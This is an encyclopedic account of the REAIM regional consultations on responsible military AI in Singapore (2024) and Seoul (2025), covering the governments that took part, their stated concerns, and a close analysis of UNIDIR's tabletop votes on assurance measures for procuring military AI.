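# The REAIM Asia-Pacific regional consultations on responsible military AI

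## The Singapore and Seoul meetings

The REAIM regional consultations for Asia and the Pacific were two meetings on the military use of artificial intelligence, held in Singapore on 26 and 27 February 2024 and in Seoul on 20 and 21 May 2025. Officials from foreign and defence ministries compared their countries' policies, discussed their hopes and fears about the technology, and considered what international summits on the subject should achieve.

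The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. A second summit followed in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024 and a third in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. Governments attend alongside companies, academics and civil society, and each summit has ended with a non-binding document that governments could endorse. The summits are held outside the United Nations but now run in parallel with a General Assembly process on the same subject, as Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes. The organisers held five regional meetings before the second summit and five more before the third. The 2024 round began in Singapore and the 2025 round in Seoul.

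The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous UN institute in Geneva that depends on voluntary funding. One of its researchers, Yasmin Afina, attended all ten meetings of the two rounds and wrote the fullest accounts of them, *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024) and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026).

Neither round settled what "AI in the military domain" covers. Armed forces do different work in different countries, from fighting wars to building airports, and some participants in 2025 wondered whether a military's ordinary cloud services or office software belonged in the discussion. In the 2026 report, Afina gives the phrase the widest possible scope, which includes both AI-guided drones and programs that predict when an aircraft will need repair.

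Two other terms came up often. A confidence-building measure is a step that makes states less likely to misread each other, such as a hotline or an arrangement for reporting incidents. Some participants in 2025 also considered sharing working examples of military AI to be a confidence-building measure. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and advises a commander, for instance on the collateral damage a strike might cause or the danger to the commander's own troops.

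### Singapore, February 2024

Singapore's defence ministry co-hosted the first meeting with the Netherlands and South Korea. Twelve other governments sent officials, according to *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024), by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs: China, Japan and Mongolia from East Asia; India and Pakistan from South Asia; Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines from Southeast Asia; and Australia and New Zealand. Including the hosts, fifteen countries took part, fourteen of them from the region. Three of them, China, India and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, four of the ten states then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), are not on the list, nor are North Korea or any Pacific island state.

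In a speech at the Seoul summit that September, Ng Eng Hen, then Singapore's defence minister, gave his country's reasons for hosting (*Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, 2024). He said that during two decades of digitalisation, governments had tried to restrain social media only after its business models were entrenched. He concluded that consensus and regulation work far better early in a technology's life, and told the other ministers that Singapore had wanted to keep up the momentum from The Hague.

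The Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue organised the event with the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, whose Military Transformations Programme handled the local organisation. According to RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024), Brigadier-General Frederick Choo of the defence ministry called for an "all-hands approach between nations, and within nations" in his keynote speech. Youn Jong Kwon, the South Korean foreign ministry's director-general for nonproliferation and nuclear affairs, argued in opening remarks that countries urgently needed norms for military AI, and that these should weigh its benefits as well as its risks.

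The first of the two days was devoted to a forecasting exercise, which the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue led for the invited officials and some additional observers. The Centre ran the same kind of exercise before all four in-person consultations in 2024. It asked participants how they would respond to the consequences of military AI in specific situations. One situation involved a country importing AI systems for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Another involved military decisions made under high tension and time pressure. Another, on decision-support systems for the police, was probably used at the Latin American meeting in Santiago, where the agenda also covered law enforcement.

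The consultation itself took up the second day, which is why Afina dates the Singapore meeting to 27 February, while the hosts and RSIS date it to 26–27 February.

The discussion that day followed the same six questions used in the other regions. Officials were asked about their region's biggest challenges in using military AI responsibly, what helped or hindered cooperation, and how to apply international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. They were also asked how their own governments were putting responsible AI into practice, what international talks should prioritize, and what the next steps in governance should be. In early 2024 this was largely stocktaking. Many of the governments had no policy on military AI yet, and the UN General Assembly had not passed its first resolution on the subject.

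### Seoul, May 2025

South Korea hosted the second meeting with Spain and the Netherlands, and UNIDIR co-organised it and facilitated the sessions. The two European governments were involved because of their place in the sequence of summit hosts. In a letter to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer as *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), the Dutch defence and foreign ministers describe the three countries as a "troika" of the earlier hosts and the next one.

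Attendance at the Seoul meeting is harder to establish than at Singapore. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025), reported around 40 officials from the foreign and defence ministries of 12 countries, plus experts from industry and think tanks. The ministry did not name the countries or make clear whether they included the hosts, and no list has surfaced in Korean or English.

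Afina reports that some participants in Seoul brought up a joint statement on AI in defence that ASEAN's defence ministers had adopted earlier that year, so Southeast Asian governments probably attended. India, the Philippines and Viet Nam appear in a footnote on the national AI strategies mentioned during the 2025 round, but the footnote covers all five meetings, and participants could have mentioned a country's strategy without its government being there. China took part in the Singapore meeting, but it is not known whether it also took part in Seoul.

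Vice Minister for Strategy and Intelligence Cho Koo-rae opened the meeting. Cho argued that military AI carries both risks and benefits, and that how countries use it will decide whether it causes instability or drives innovation. Cho said rules should therefore come from a "comprehensive and balanced perspective", and that reaching them would take collective work, including agreement on key principles and the involvement of people outside government. Youn had made a similar argument at the Singapore meeting fifteen months earlier. South Korea's basic position had hardly changed since then, although the country had hosted a summit and co-sponsored a UN resolution. The ministry published its release on the first day of the meeting, so it covers the opening but not the discussion that followed.

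The agenda had three parts, which UNIDIR used in all five regions with small local adjustments:

- *National policies and practices.* Governments described their priorities, the ways in which their armed forces were adopting AI (if they were), and any strategy documents or good practices that others could use.
- *Looking back.* Governments discussed why they had or had not endorsed the documents from the first two summits, and whether REAIM had made any difference in their region.
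- *Looking ahead.* Participants proposed themes for the third summit and its closing document, and considered how REAIM should relate to the work under way at the UN.

UNIDIR also ran a tabletop exercise in which participants worked through a fictional scenario about buying and using military AI. Officials were joined by people from companies, universities, civil society and international organisations, a few of whom had already spoken on an opening panel. After the consultation, UNIDIR led a separate one-day round table for experts and industry from the region. State representatives could attend, but it was the experts who gave their views on the situation in the region and on what policy should tackle first. They then went deeper into governance and into security topics that UNIDIR had picked for the region.

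The consultation itself grew from one day in Singapore to two in Seoul, and people outside government had a larger part in it. The South Korean ministry mentioned experts from the UN and think tanks in 2024, and industry a year later. The tabletop exercise replaced the forecasting day and answered a recommendation from the 2024 round. Officials in Seoul also had to account for what their governments had done about two summit documents, which nobody could have asked in the same way in Singapore.

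The label also changed, from "Asia" to "Asia-Pacific", although Australia and New Zealand had been at the first meeting. The change in Pakistan's role mattered more. Pakistan attended the Singapore meeting as one of the Asian states, but in 2025 it co-hosted a separate consultation for West Asia and the Middle East, in Islamabad on 17–18 June. The country may also have gone to Seoul, but it probably contributed to the second round mainly through the Islamabad meeting. The regional boundary confused even the Netherlands, one of the conveners. In their letter of December 2025, the Dutch ministers listed the Islamabad meeting as the one for "Asia" and left out Seoul. They also described a Latin American consultation as a possibility a week after it had taken place in New York, so the omission of Seoul looks like an oversight.

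### The change of summit date

The officials who met in Seoul were preparing for a summit that the South Korean ministry said would take place on 11–12 September 2025, less than four months later. It took place in February 2026 instead, and no official reason for the change is known.

Official papers from the following winter show how late the preparations ran. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the February dates on 4 December, in *Spain will host an international summit on the responsible use* (2025). On 16 December the Spanish cabinet authorised up to three million euros for the event. *Autorizados compromisos de gasto para permitir al Ministerio de Asuntos Exteriores* (2025), from the Ministerio de Hacienda, explains that special authorisation was needed because the budget line had no money in it. The foreign ministry and the city of A Coruña signed their agreement on 21 January,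 two weeks before the delegations arrived. By then the ceiling had come down to two million euros. The agreement, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado as *Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026* (2026), also makes the foreign ministry responsible for the regional consultations, all five of which were already over. These papers are weak evidence that a shortage of money or time in Spain caused the summit to miss its earlier date. Neither the cabinet's announcement nor the agreement mentions that date, and the cabinet approved the spending three months after it had passed.

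*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by RSIS analysts Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, calls the delay "inadvertent", without giving a cause, and argues that governments lost some momentum in the meantime. When ministers met in A Coruña, the views officials had expressed at the Asia-Pacific consultation in May 2025 were more than eight months old, and the region had no second consultation to update them.

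### The written record

No chair's summary, transcript or agreed text from either meeting appears to be public. For Singapore there are short notices from the South Korean foreign ministry and RSIS, and a few sentences in Ng's speech. For Seoul there is little beyond the ministry's release. Almost everything else known about what governments told each other comes from Afina's two reports.

Both reports are one researcher's summaries, though Afina attended the meetings, and colleagues and outside readers reviewed the texts. Both carry a note that the views expressed are the author's sole responsibility and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN, UNIDIR or its sponsors. The participating governments did not adopt either report, so nothing in them commits a state. Afina also includes UNIDIR's own observations, which are not always easy to distinguish from participants' remarks.

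South Korea and Spain paid for the 2026 report. Microsoft and eight governments, including South Korea and the Netherlands, funded the UNIDIR programme behind the 2024 report. Such funding is normal for UNIDIR, which relies on voluntary contributions, and the 2026 report has a section on REAIM's difficulties. Still, UNIDIR's praise for the consultations warrants some caution, because two of the governments that convened them also helped pay for the assessment.

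A greater difficulty is that both reports pool the five regions. Afina organises views by theme and typically attributes them to "a number of participants" or "many states", rarely to a country and only occasionally to a region. This makes the Asia-Pacific's views hard to identify. Afina illustrates how regions rank the risks differently with one example each from Latin America and the Caribbean, West Asia and the Middle East, and Africa, but none from the Asia-Pacific. A passage on mistrust and escalation in South Asia does not name a meeting, and could as easily have come from the one Pakistan hosted in Islamabad as from the one in Seoul. An annex does break down the results of the tabletop exercise by region. For most other points, the reports show that governments at one or more of the five meetings held a view, but only an explicit mention of the region ties it to Singapore or Seoul.

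## What governments in the region wanted and feared

Asian governments ranked the dangers of military AI differently, according to one of the few passages in Afina's 2024 report that concern Asia alone. Afina does not name the governments, but writes that some worried most about misuse and about the technology reaching "malicious" actors. Others were more concerned with humanitarian harm, and some gave priority to strategic stability, nuclear weapons and regional stability.

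### Three priorities

The best reason to put misuse first is that AI is easier to obtain than most military technology. Many models cost little or nothing, and a group that cannot build a missile can adapt a commercial drone. Participants in the 2024 round also worried about hacktivists using generative AI to write malware. Armed groups do not take part in summits, so commitments between governments restrain them only indirectly. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), the UN Secretary-General's report on the views of member states, notes that governments also have no multilateral framework for controlling the spread of weapons that use AI.

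Even when weapons stay with their intended users, a disciplined army can kill civilians if a hurried commander trusts a decision-support system too much, or if the system was trained on data that do not reflect the place where the army is fighting. Participants raised both problems in 2024, though Afina does not link either to Singapore. International humanitarian law already binds every government that attended, so work on compliance could start without a new agreement.

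Participants in Singapore disagreed about whether to ban certain uses of military AI. Some wanted to prohibit uses such as highly destructive ones because of their humanitarian impact, while allowing or even favouring systems meant only to "neutralize" an adversary. Others preferred to judge case by case, because a blanket ban might also rule out useful systems. The proposed distinction would be hard to apply, since neutralising a radar station can mean jamming it or killing its crew.

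The argument for focusing on strategic stability is that a nuclear war would kill far more people than an insurgent's drone, and three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, attended. AI could make such a war more likely even if no government let a machine decide on a launch. A false early warning might be enough to start one, or operations might move too fast for leaders to find the error. Several states warned the UN that the speed of AI-supported operations, or a technical failure, could cause unintended escalation.

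The governments at the Singapore consultation saw these priorities as compatible, and some measures serve more than one. Good records of what a system did, for example, help investigators after a civilian death and help a government explain an accident to its neighbour.

Across the five regions, Afina found that some armed forces had teams working only on AI. Others, perhaps most, relied on people who also covered other new technologies and cyber defence. An office with such broad duties can prepare for talks on nuclear risk or write guidance for legal reviews, but it will struggle to do both well.

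Some policies also conflict. Restricting open-source models might keep them from insurgents, but it would also keep them from poorer armed forces, and Afina records a concern that controls should not unfairly disadvantage states with few resources. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, called for an international framework that would help disadvantaged nations catch up and address possible biases in how people define "responsible" use, the news agency Bernama reported (Mohd Asri, 2024). A government with those concerns would probably scrutinise any restriction on access before agreeing to it.

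### Why the sea dominated

Afina describes maritime security as a central and contentious issue in Asia. Governments wanted AI to help them guard their sea borders and their sovereignty offshore. The 2024 report does not mention a particular dispute, but China, Malaysia, the Philippines and Viet Nam all attended and have overlapping claims in the South China Sea.

Geography also makes autonomy more attractive at sea than in many other places, because communication links far from shore are difficult and sometimes impossible to maintain. A remotely piloted boat that loses its link can do little except stop or return, while one with autonomous functions can keep navigating and monitoring the area. But without the link, nobody ashore can correct its mistakes.

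Asian governments insisted on clear and robust acceptance tests, especially for off-the-shelf systems bought abroad. Buyers run these tests before taking a system into service. Governments wanted them partly to check that a product could operate in, and adapt to, their own waters. A vessel trained on northern European shipping, for instance, might fail to recognise small wooden fishing boats.

Such tests require test ranges, local data and engineers who know what to look for. Singapore's Ministry of Defence has had principles for this kind of work since 2021, covering accountability for outcomes, appropriate testing and assurance, designing systems from the start to withstand cyber and other attacks, and the risks of AI failure. Governments with less money would find such principles easier to adopt than to carry out. At the expert round tables of 2025, participants from several regions asked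 for an international guideline on what to expect of suppliers, partly because some states cannot assess a system independently.

The sea was still important a year later, when UNIDIR had participants in its Seoul tabletop exercise consider buying uncrewed maritime vehicles. The other four regions considered aerial ones. ASEAN's defence ministers had also discussed protecting critical underwater infrastructure that February. According to Singapore's Ministry of Defence, Singapore and Thailand had submitted a paper proposing that the region's militaries explore cooperation on protecting it.

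Many participants in Singapore thought that the effect of AI on international maritime law needed more study. Afina does not list their questions, but an obvious one is whether an uncrewed vessel has a warship's immunity. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew, so the answer is open to argument. It would matter a good deal if another navy picked up such a vessel in disputed waters.

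### Grey zones and monitoring

"Grey zone" operations, which were also a prominent topic in Singapore, are hostile acts that fall between peace and active conflict. Afina gives the example of a cyber operation. Harassing another country's vessels without opening fire would also count.

Humanitarian law applies in armed conflict. Below that threshold, human rights law and national laws set stricter limits on the use of force, so a navy may deploy a system without being sure which rules it has to follow. Governments at the 2024 meeting for South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia made research on this a priority. Afina records only that the subject was prominent at the Singapore meeting.

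Asian governments also wanted compliance with the law to begin at the design stage and continue for as long as a system is in use. They strongly emphasized realistic monitoring and enforcement, based on scientific evidence and the advice of technical experts. Monitoring military AI is harder than counting missiles because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone selects its own targets, and a software update can change that overnight. Afina describes no specific mechanism for solving this problem.

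Some states in Asia, like some in Latin America, wanted companies to learn more about the law too. They said developers who build systems for a war effort might count as taking a direct part in hostilities, which would make them lawful targets.

### The ASEAN statement and the views of named governments

The joint statement that participants mentioned in Seoul comes closest to a shared Southeast Asian position. ASEAN's defence ministers adopted it in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025, on behalf of all ten members, including the four that had been absent from Singapore. In it, ASEAN (2025) gives four examples of risk: an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict. All but overdependence are mainly dangers between states. The statement does not mention non-state armed groups or nuclear weapons, although both had come up in Singapore.

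The ministers also acknowledged that their armed forces were already using AI, and called for safeguards that include human judgement and control over the use of force. They then made four commitments:

- to promote accountable and responsible use, on the understanding that accountability can never pass to a machine;
- to narrow the gaps between members through training, joint research, technical assistance and the transfer of technology on agreed terms;
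- to develop cooperation on AI, including through ASEAN's existing bodies for cyber defence;
- to encourage the expert working groups of the ADMM-Plus, in which ASEAN's defence ministries meet eight partners, to take up AI.

These commitments are modest. The ministers set no deadlines, created no duty to report and proposed no hotline. The second commitment probably matters most to the poorer members, and the fourth has some diplomatic value because the eight partners include both China and the United States. The record of a later workshop of ASEAN defence institutes, published by RSIS, still lists disparities between members as a key challenge, along with vulnerability to cyberattack.

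According to VOV World's *Vietnam initiates cooperation orientation at ADMM Retreat*, Viet Nam's deputy defence minister, General Nguyen Tan Cuong, credited Malaysia with initiating the statement, welcomed it as a timely response and hoped that countries would share their experience. Singapore's defence minister, Ng, has put more weight on keeping people in charge in a crisis. He welcomed the Seoul summit's guidelines for "ensuring appropriate human decision making at crisis points", according to *Dr Ng*, a release by Singapore's Ministry of Defence.

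By the deadline of 11 April 2025, eight of the fourteen regional governments that took part in the Singapore meeting had submitted written views to the UN Secretary-General: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea. Australia, Malaysia, Mongolia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam had not.

The individual replies are in an annex. The Secretary-General's summary combines them with replies from the rest of the world without attributing views to particular governments, so it doesn't show what any one of the eight thinks. Several concerns in the summary match those raised in Singapore, including the spread of AI to non-state actors, harm to civilians and the use of AI in nuclear command systems. The summary also mentions excessive reliance on outside suppliers, which is similar to the Asian concern about systems bought abroad. *Artificial intelligence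 and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, reports that the General Assembly has since agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026.

### Missing voices, money and urgency

Participants in Seoul noted that parts of the region, particularly the Pacific Islands, remained underrepresented. Others therefore stressed geographical diversity and capacity-building in international forums. Afina places these remarks in the 2026 report's section on experts, industry and civil society, so they may not have come from governments.

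Only three of the Pacific island states, Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Tonga, have regular armed forces, which may help explain why organisers of a military meeting overlooked the subregion. But the islands have very large waters to monitor and few ships, so they would have had as much to say about surveillance at sea as most of the governments that came to Singapore.

Many participants also reported trouble with funding, including at international, regional and academic institutions, and expected to depend more on philanthropy. They added that people in the region did not always feel much urgency, because little had been done to raise awareness. These problems reinforce each other, because a lack of money limits the events and publications that would lead more people to ask for funding.

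### Confidence-building

Confidence-building measures were popular in all five regions in 2025, though nothing ties a particular proposal to an Asia-Pacific government.

An accident at sea is a useful test of what each would add. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat rams a neighbour's coastguard ship, and the neighbour cannot tell whether it was an attack.

Hotlines would help in the first few minutes. The boat's owner could call, explain that the boat was out of control and ask the neighbour to hold fire. Afina mentions hotlines as a safeguard but doesn't explain how they would work. The neighbour would have to answer and believe the caller, and a government that had ordered an attack might tell the same story. The caller also might not know yet what went wrong, especially if a foreign company wrote the software.

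**Incident reporting** would come later, after the owner had investigated. It would then tell the neighbour, and perhaps other governments, what had happened and what changes it had made. Participants suggested borrowing from existing arrangements in cybersecurity and shipping. In the tabletop exercises they worked through many of the steps: suspending the system, sending in a forensics unit, reconstructing the decisions people had made, and informing neighbours and allies. They also thought governments could report such cases internationally so that others could learn from them.

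An honest report shows an adversary what a system can do and how it fails. Experts at the round tables acknowledged that secrecy and distrust make people reluctant to share information about military AI, and they did not settle how much to share. Reporting can also fail inside a government, since a foreign ministry cannot report an accident that the navy has not told it about. Participants wanted agencies to notify one another of incidents, as some already do in the cyber field.

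**Third-party observation** would have an outsider watch the boat's trials or examine its records after the collision. The neighbour would have more reason to trust this person than to trust the owner. Participants also discussed audits, checks on training data and red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Confidentiality was again the main objection. Some participants proposed vetting the reviewers thoroughly, or giving the work to another government body or to parliament. A domestic review would protect secrets but do little to reassure the country whose ship had been hit. Participants were also unsure how to choose a body to lead a joint investigation.

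Expert dialogue works more slowly. In "Track II" talks, academics, former officials and other specialists meet without negotiating for their governments. They can agree on what terms mean and try out ideas that serving officials would have to avoid. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have run such talks on AI and international security since October 2019. Participants in the 2025 consultations saw these talks as evidence that work on specific problems can build trust.

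Experts cannot commit their governments, and participants recognised that dialogue depends on political will. The regional format also did little to address the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2025 the United States joined the meeting for Europe and North America, so it would not have met China in Seoul even if China attended. Participants said that confidence-building work had to cross geopolitical blocs.

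Participants called a promise on nuclear weapons "low-hanging fruit". In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants thought that other nuclear-armed states could join the commitment, and later the wider international community. A government that has no wish to automate a launch gives up little by making such a promise, and its rival gets some assurance against one kind of catastrophic accident.

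Outsiders have no obvious way to check a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and bad information could still mislead the person deciding. Round-table participants wanted governments to look at every use of AI in nuclear command, including the surveillance and early-warning systems that inform leaders. They warned that an adversary could corrupt a system's data in a covert cyber operation before anyone switched the system on. A president could then keep full control of the decision and still act on a false alarm. Extending the promise across Asia would also require India, Pakistan and North Korea to agree.

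## How participants in Seoul voted on buying military AI

UNIDIR's tabletop exercise is the best evidence of what participants in Seoul would put first when they could not have everything, because Afina gives the voting results for each region. Participants played officials of a state in an escalating fictional conflict, who had two months to buy three AI systems:

- *Electronic warfare.* AI-based equipment to disrupt the adversary's radio, infrared and radar signals.
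- *A surveillance swarm.* A group of stealthy uncrewed vehicles that navigate autonomously and track illicit goods moved by the adversary. These were maritime vehicles in Seoul and aerial ones elsewhere.
- *Decision support.* An upgrade to existing battle-management software that would advise commanders, including on the use of force.

UNIDIR had drawn up ten "assurance measures", conditions a buyer can set to check that a system is lawful, reliable and secure. Participants discussed the measures in groups, then each person chose three per system, and the groups compared results. Officials and outside experts voted together, and Afina does not separate their votes.

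Two months is very little time for a defence purchase. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes Replicator, an American programme meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems unusually fast, which still allowed 18 to 24 months. Britain's limit for digital programmes is three years. Ukraine comes closer to the scenario, since its military units can order directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. UNIDIR chose the deadline to reflect the worldwide trend towards faster buying. The deadline may also have influenced the votes, because a buyer can add a clause to a contract in two months but can hardly train a team of engineers.

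### The ten measures

The table gives each measure's share of the Asia-Pacific votes for each system, in per cent.

| Measure | What it means | Electronic warfare | Swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative legal reviews | Regular checks that the system complies with international law | 14.7 | 6.5 | 17.9 |
| Iterative performance reviews | Regular checks of precision, usefulness and consistency | 18.9 | 18.5 | 12.6 |
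| Independent third-party review | Regular audits by an outside body | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Control of maintenance | The buyer takes over all upkeep, including retraining the AI | 5.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| Control of decommissioning | The buyer takes over disposal and the deletion of data | 1.1 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Access to pre-deployment information | The buyer sees the training data, test methods and laboratory history | 15.8 | 17.4 | 14.7 |
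| Digital forensics | Tools and procedures for investigating what the system did, with a division of responsibilities | 8.4 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Consistent reliability | The supplier answers for reliability throughout the system's life | 18.9 | 23.9 | 18.9 |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | The supplier must report weaknesses discovered after the sale | 14.7 | 9.8 | 20 |
| Supplier backdoor | The supplier can enter systems in use to look for new weaknesses | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0 |

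Each person had three votes, and the percentages are shares of all votes cast, so a measure that everybody chose would have received only a third. The 20% for disclosure means that about three in five voters picked it.

Reliability was the only measure to come first or second for all three systems. For electronic warfare it tied with performance reviews, for the swarm it led clearly, and for decision support it came just behind disclosure. But participants across the regions said that reliability still needed a clear definition, and without one a supplier could easily promise it.

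The reviews are "iterative" because AI systems keep changing after delivery. Many states have a treaty duty to review the legality of new weapons, but as Goussac and Boulanin point out, the treaty does not define "new", so it is unclear when an updated model needs another review. Some AI systems may not count as weapons. A contract that requires regular reviews avoids both problems.

Participants in Seoul favoured legal reviews much more for decision-support software than for the swarm. Participants in several regions said they wanted the reviews for decision support because the software's advice can affect civilians directly and bears on how an armed force applies humanitarian law. Reviewing a swarm that only carries out surveillance may have seemed less urgent.

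Participants in Seoul also wanted suppliers to report weaknesses, but did not want to give them a backdoor into the system to look for those weaknesses. For decision support, disclosure ranked first and the backdoor received no votes. This is a sensible position for a military, since an adversary might find the backdoor too. But it means the supplier has to discover problems through its own tests or from other customers, and the buyer cannot easily tell whether the supplier is looking for them.

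### How many people voted

Afina published percentages without vote totals. The counts that follow are estimates inferred here from how those percentages were rounded, not UNIDIR data.

In the Seoul vote on electronic warfare, the smallest nonzero share was 1.1%, for control of decommissioning. If that was a single vote, the total was between 87 and 95, and only 95 reproduces the other figures. For instance, 18 of 95 votes is 18.9%. The same method gives totals of 92 votes on the swarm and 95 on decision support. At three votes per participant, these totals imply about 32 voters, a few of whom left a vote unused.

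These are the smallest totals that fit. Twice as many votes would also fit, but only if every measure had received an even number of votes for all three systems, which is very unlikely. A total of 32 is also plausible because South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted around 40 officials, besides the experts, though it would mean that some of those present did not vote.

One vote in Seoul counted for about one percentage point. At the Latin American and Caribbean meeting, the smallest total for electronic warfare is 24 votes, or eight people, so each vote counted for about four points. Afina scaled each region's votes to 100% so that regions could be compared, but this also makes the preferences of eight people look as reliable as those of 32.

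### What differed between regions

The next table shows four of the results and the approximate number of voters in each region. The results are percentages from Afina's annex.

| Region | Voters (inferred) | Maintenance, electronic warfare | Legal reviews, swarm | Disclosure, decision support | Third-party review, decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 32 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 20 | 1.1 |
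| Africa | 45 | 17 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Europe and North America | 11 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 3.2 | 16.1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 8.3 | 25 | 14.8 | 11.1 |
| West Asia and the Middle East | 23 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 4.4 |

The share of votes for disclosure for decision support was highest in the Asia-Pacific. The gap with Africa is robust, because about 13 people in Seoul would have had to choose another option to close it. The gap with Europe and North America probably holds too, although that region's column in the annex adds up to only 93.4%, a shortfall equal to two of its 31 votes. Even if both were for disclosure, the region's share would be 9.7%, less than half of Seoul's. The lead over Latin America and the Caribbean is weak, because it would have reversed if two people there had voted differently.

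Legal reviews of the swarm received their lowest share of votes in Seoul, but three more votes would have brought that share level with Africa's. The difference from Latin America and the Caribbean is more robust, as six people chose legal reviews at each meeting, out of about 31 in Seoul and only eight at the other. But the two groups were considering different vehicles, and the Latin American and Caribbean meeting also covered law enforcement, which may have made tracking illicit goods seem more of a legal matter.

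Across all three systems, outside review received one of 282 votes in Seoul and ten of 93 in Europe and North America. Its share in Seoul was even smaller than in West Asia and the Middle East, where Afina notes how few votes it received.

Afina's commentary on maintenance does not match the figures in the annex. Afina describes votes for electronic warfare as concentrated on access to information, control of maintenance and reliability, and finds a strong emphasis on maintenance in all five regions. But maintenance came seventh of the ten measures in Seoul and received only one vote (3.3%) in Europe and North America. The three measures together took 40% of votes in Seoul but only 23% in Europe and North America, less than the 30% they would have received there if votes had been spread evenly over all ten.

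Across the three systems, maintenance received about 6% of the votes in Seoul, 16% in Africa and 14% in West Asia and the Middle East. Those gaps are too wide for a few votes to explain. Participants in Seoul resembled those from Europe and North America on maintenance, and those from West Asia on outside review. Afina links the West Asian preferences to the large share of research that government agencies carry out there, and the European and North American preferences to public–private partnerships, but doesn't explain the Seoul results. As Afina also cautions, the figures indicate the preferences of the people present, not the positions of governments.

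### Skills and secrecy

Many participants across the regions wanted suppliers to hand over maintenance completely, but most of them said they lacked the staff and technical skills to maintain the systems themselves. A handover also conflicts with the demand for reliability, because a supplier can hardly guarantee a system that someone else retrains. UNIDIR deliberately included such conflicts in the list.

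In Seoul, reliability received 58 votes across the three systems and maintenance received 17, so most voters preferred to leave the work and the responsibility with the supplier. They may have doubted their own countries' skills or thought two months was too short for a handover.

Leaving maintenance to a foreign company carries its own risk. Irma Argüello of the NPSGlobal Foundation spoke about this risk at UN talks in Geneva in June 2026. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) warns that a state may think it is buying a capability when it is "importing dependency". Argüello advises buyers to find out who controls remote updates, what the supplier owes its home government, and whether the buyer can audit the supplier or end the contract. In a war, a company that stopped sending updates could do as much damage as a technical fault.

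As a compromise, the supplier could teach the buyer's engineers during and after the sale. States that see themselves mainly as customers asked for this kind of knowledge transfer in 2025. The teaching would not have helped within the exercise's two months, but a contract signed by then could have required it for later.

Participants thought an independent reviewer could supply expertise that a government lacks and make a purchase more legitimate to the public. Outside review raises the same concern about military secrets as third-party observation between states, and participants suggested looking for technical ways to preserve confidentiality.

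Goussac and Boulanin argue that buyers must be able to test suppliers' claims, either with their own experts or through evaluators they trust. Britain is trying a mixture of the two. In November 2025 its defence ministry began piloting the AI Model Arena, a platform developed with the company Advai to test models against the ministry's own benchmarks.

Almost no one in Seoul voted for outside review. This is somewhat worrying because performance reviews and access to pre-deployment information, which were both popular, require people who can interpret the results. A ministry without such people could receive all the training data and still have to rely on the supplier to explain it. The ballot did not include the buyer's own acceptance tests, which Asian governments had asked for in 2024, so some voters may have assumed that those would happen anyway. Voters could also choose only three measures,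 so a low vote does not mean that they thought a measure was worthless.

### After an incident

The second part of the exercise was about using AI. Participants reviewed an operation in which a system at first worked as instructed, but its use had unintended consequences, partly as a side effect and partly through a malfunction. The European and North American meeting skipped this part for lack of time. Afina combines the lessons from the other four meetings, so none can be attributed to Seoul in particular.

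Participants worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, especially when there is little time to decide. They wanted training before deployment and a record of whatever might have influenced a decision. This record would help investigators determine whether a commander had weighed the software's advice or simply accepted it. Investigators would also have to establish whether the people and objects hit were lawful targets, whether the operation was militarily necessary, and whether the rules of engagement complied with international law.

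Participants found liability harder to settle. They accepted that some error is unavoidable, as with conventional weapons, but disputed what should count as "predictable" in an AI system. The supplier or the armed force could have done something about a predictable failure, so participants wanted to examine the contract and have clear rules on who pays for damage and compensation. Without terms on liability after the sale, buyers in the Global South might have no effective legal remedy against a foreign supplier.

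Some of these ideas reached the next summit. Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) asks governments and others to consider digital forensics and clear procedures for after-action reviews. It does not mention a duty on suppliers to disclose vulnerabilities, which was the most popular measure for decision support in Seoul.

Participants also proposed building kill switches into the system and setting zones around protected sites where it would not operate. They wanted better interfaces, because a commander in a hurry may look at little beyond the screen. Decision-support software should display the estimated collateral damage and the presence of civilians alongside its recommendation. If it gives a "success rate", the user needs to know what counts as success, because otherwise a strike that destroys its target and kills a family next door could appear as a good result. If it gives a risk score,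 the interface should explain which information went into the score, where the data came from and how much weight each part received.

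## Where rules should be made, and what governments signed

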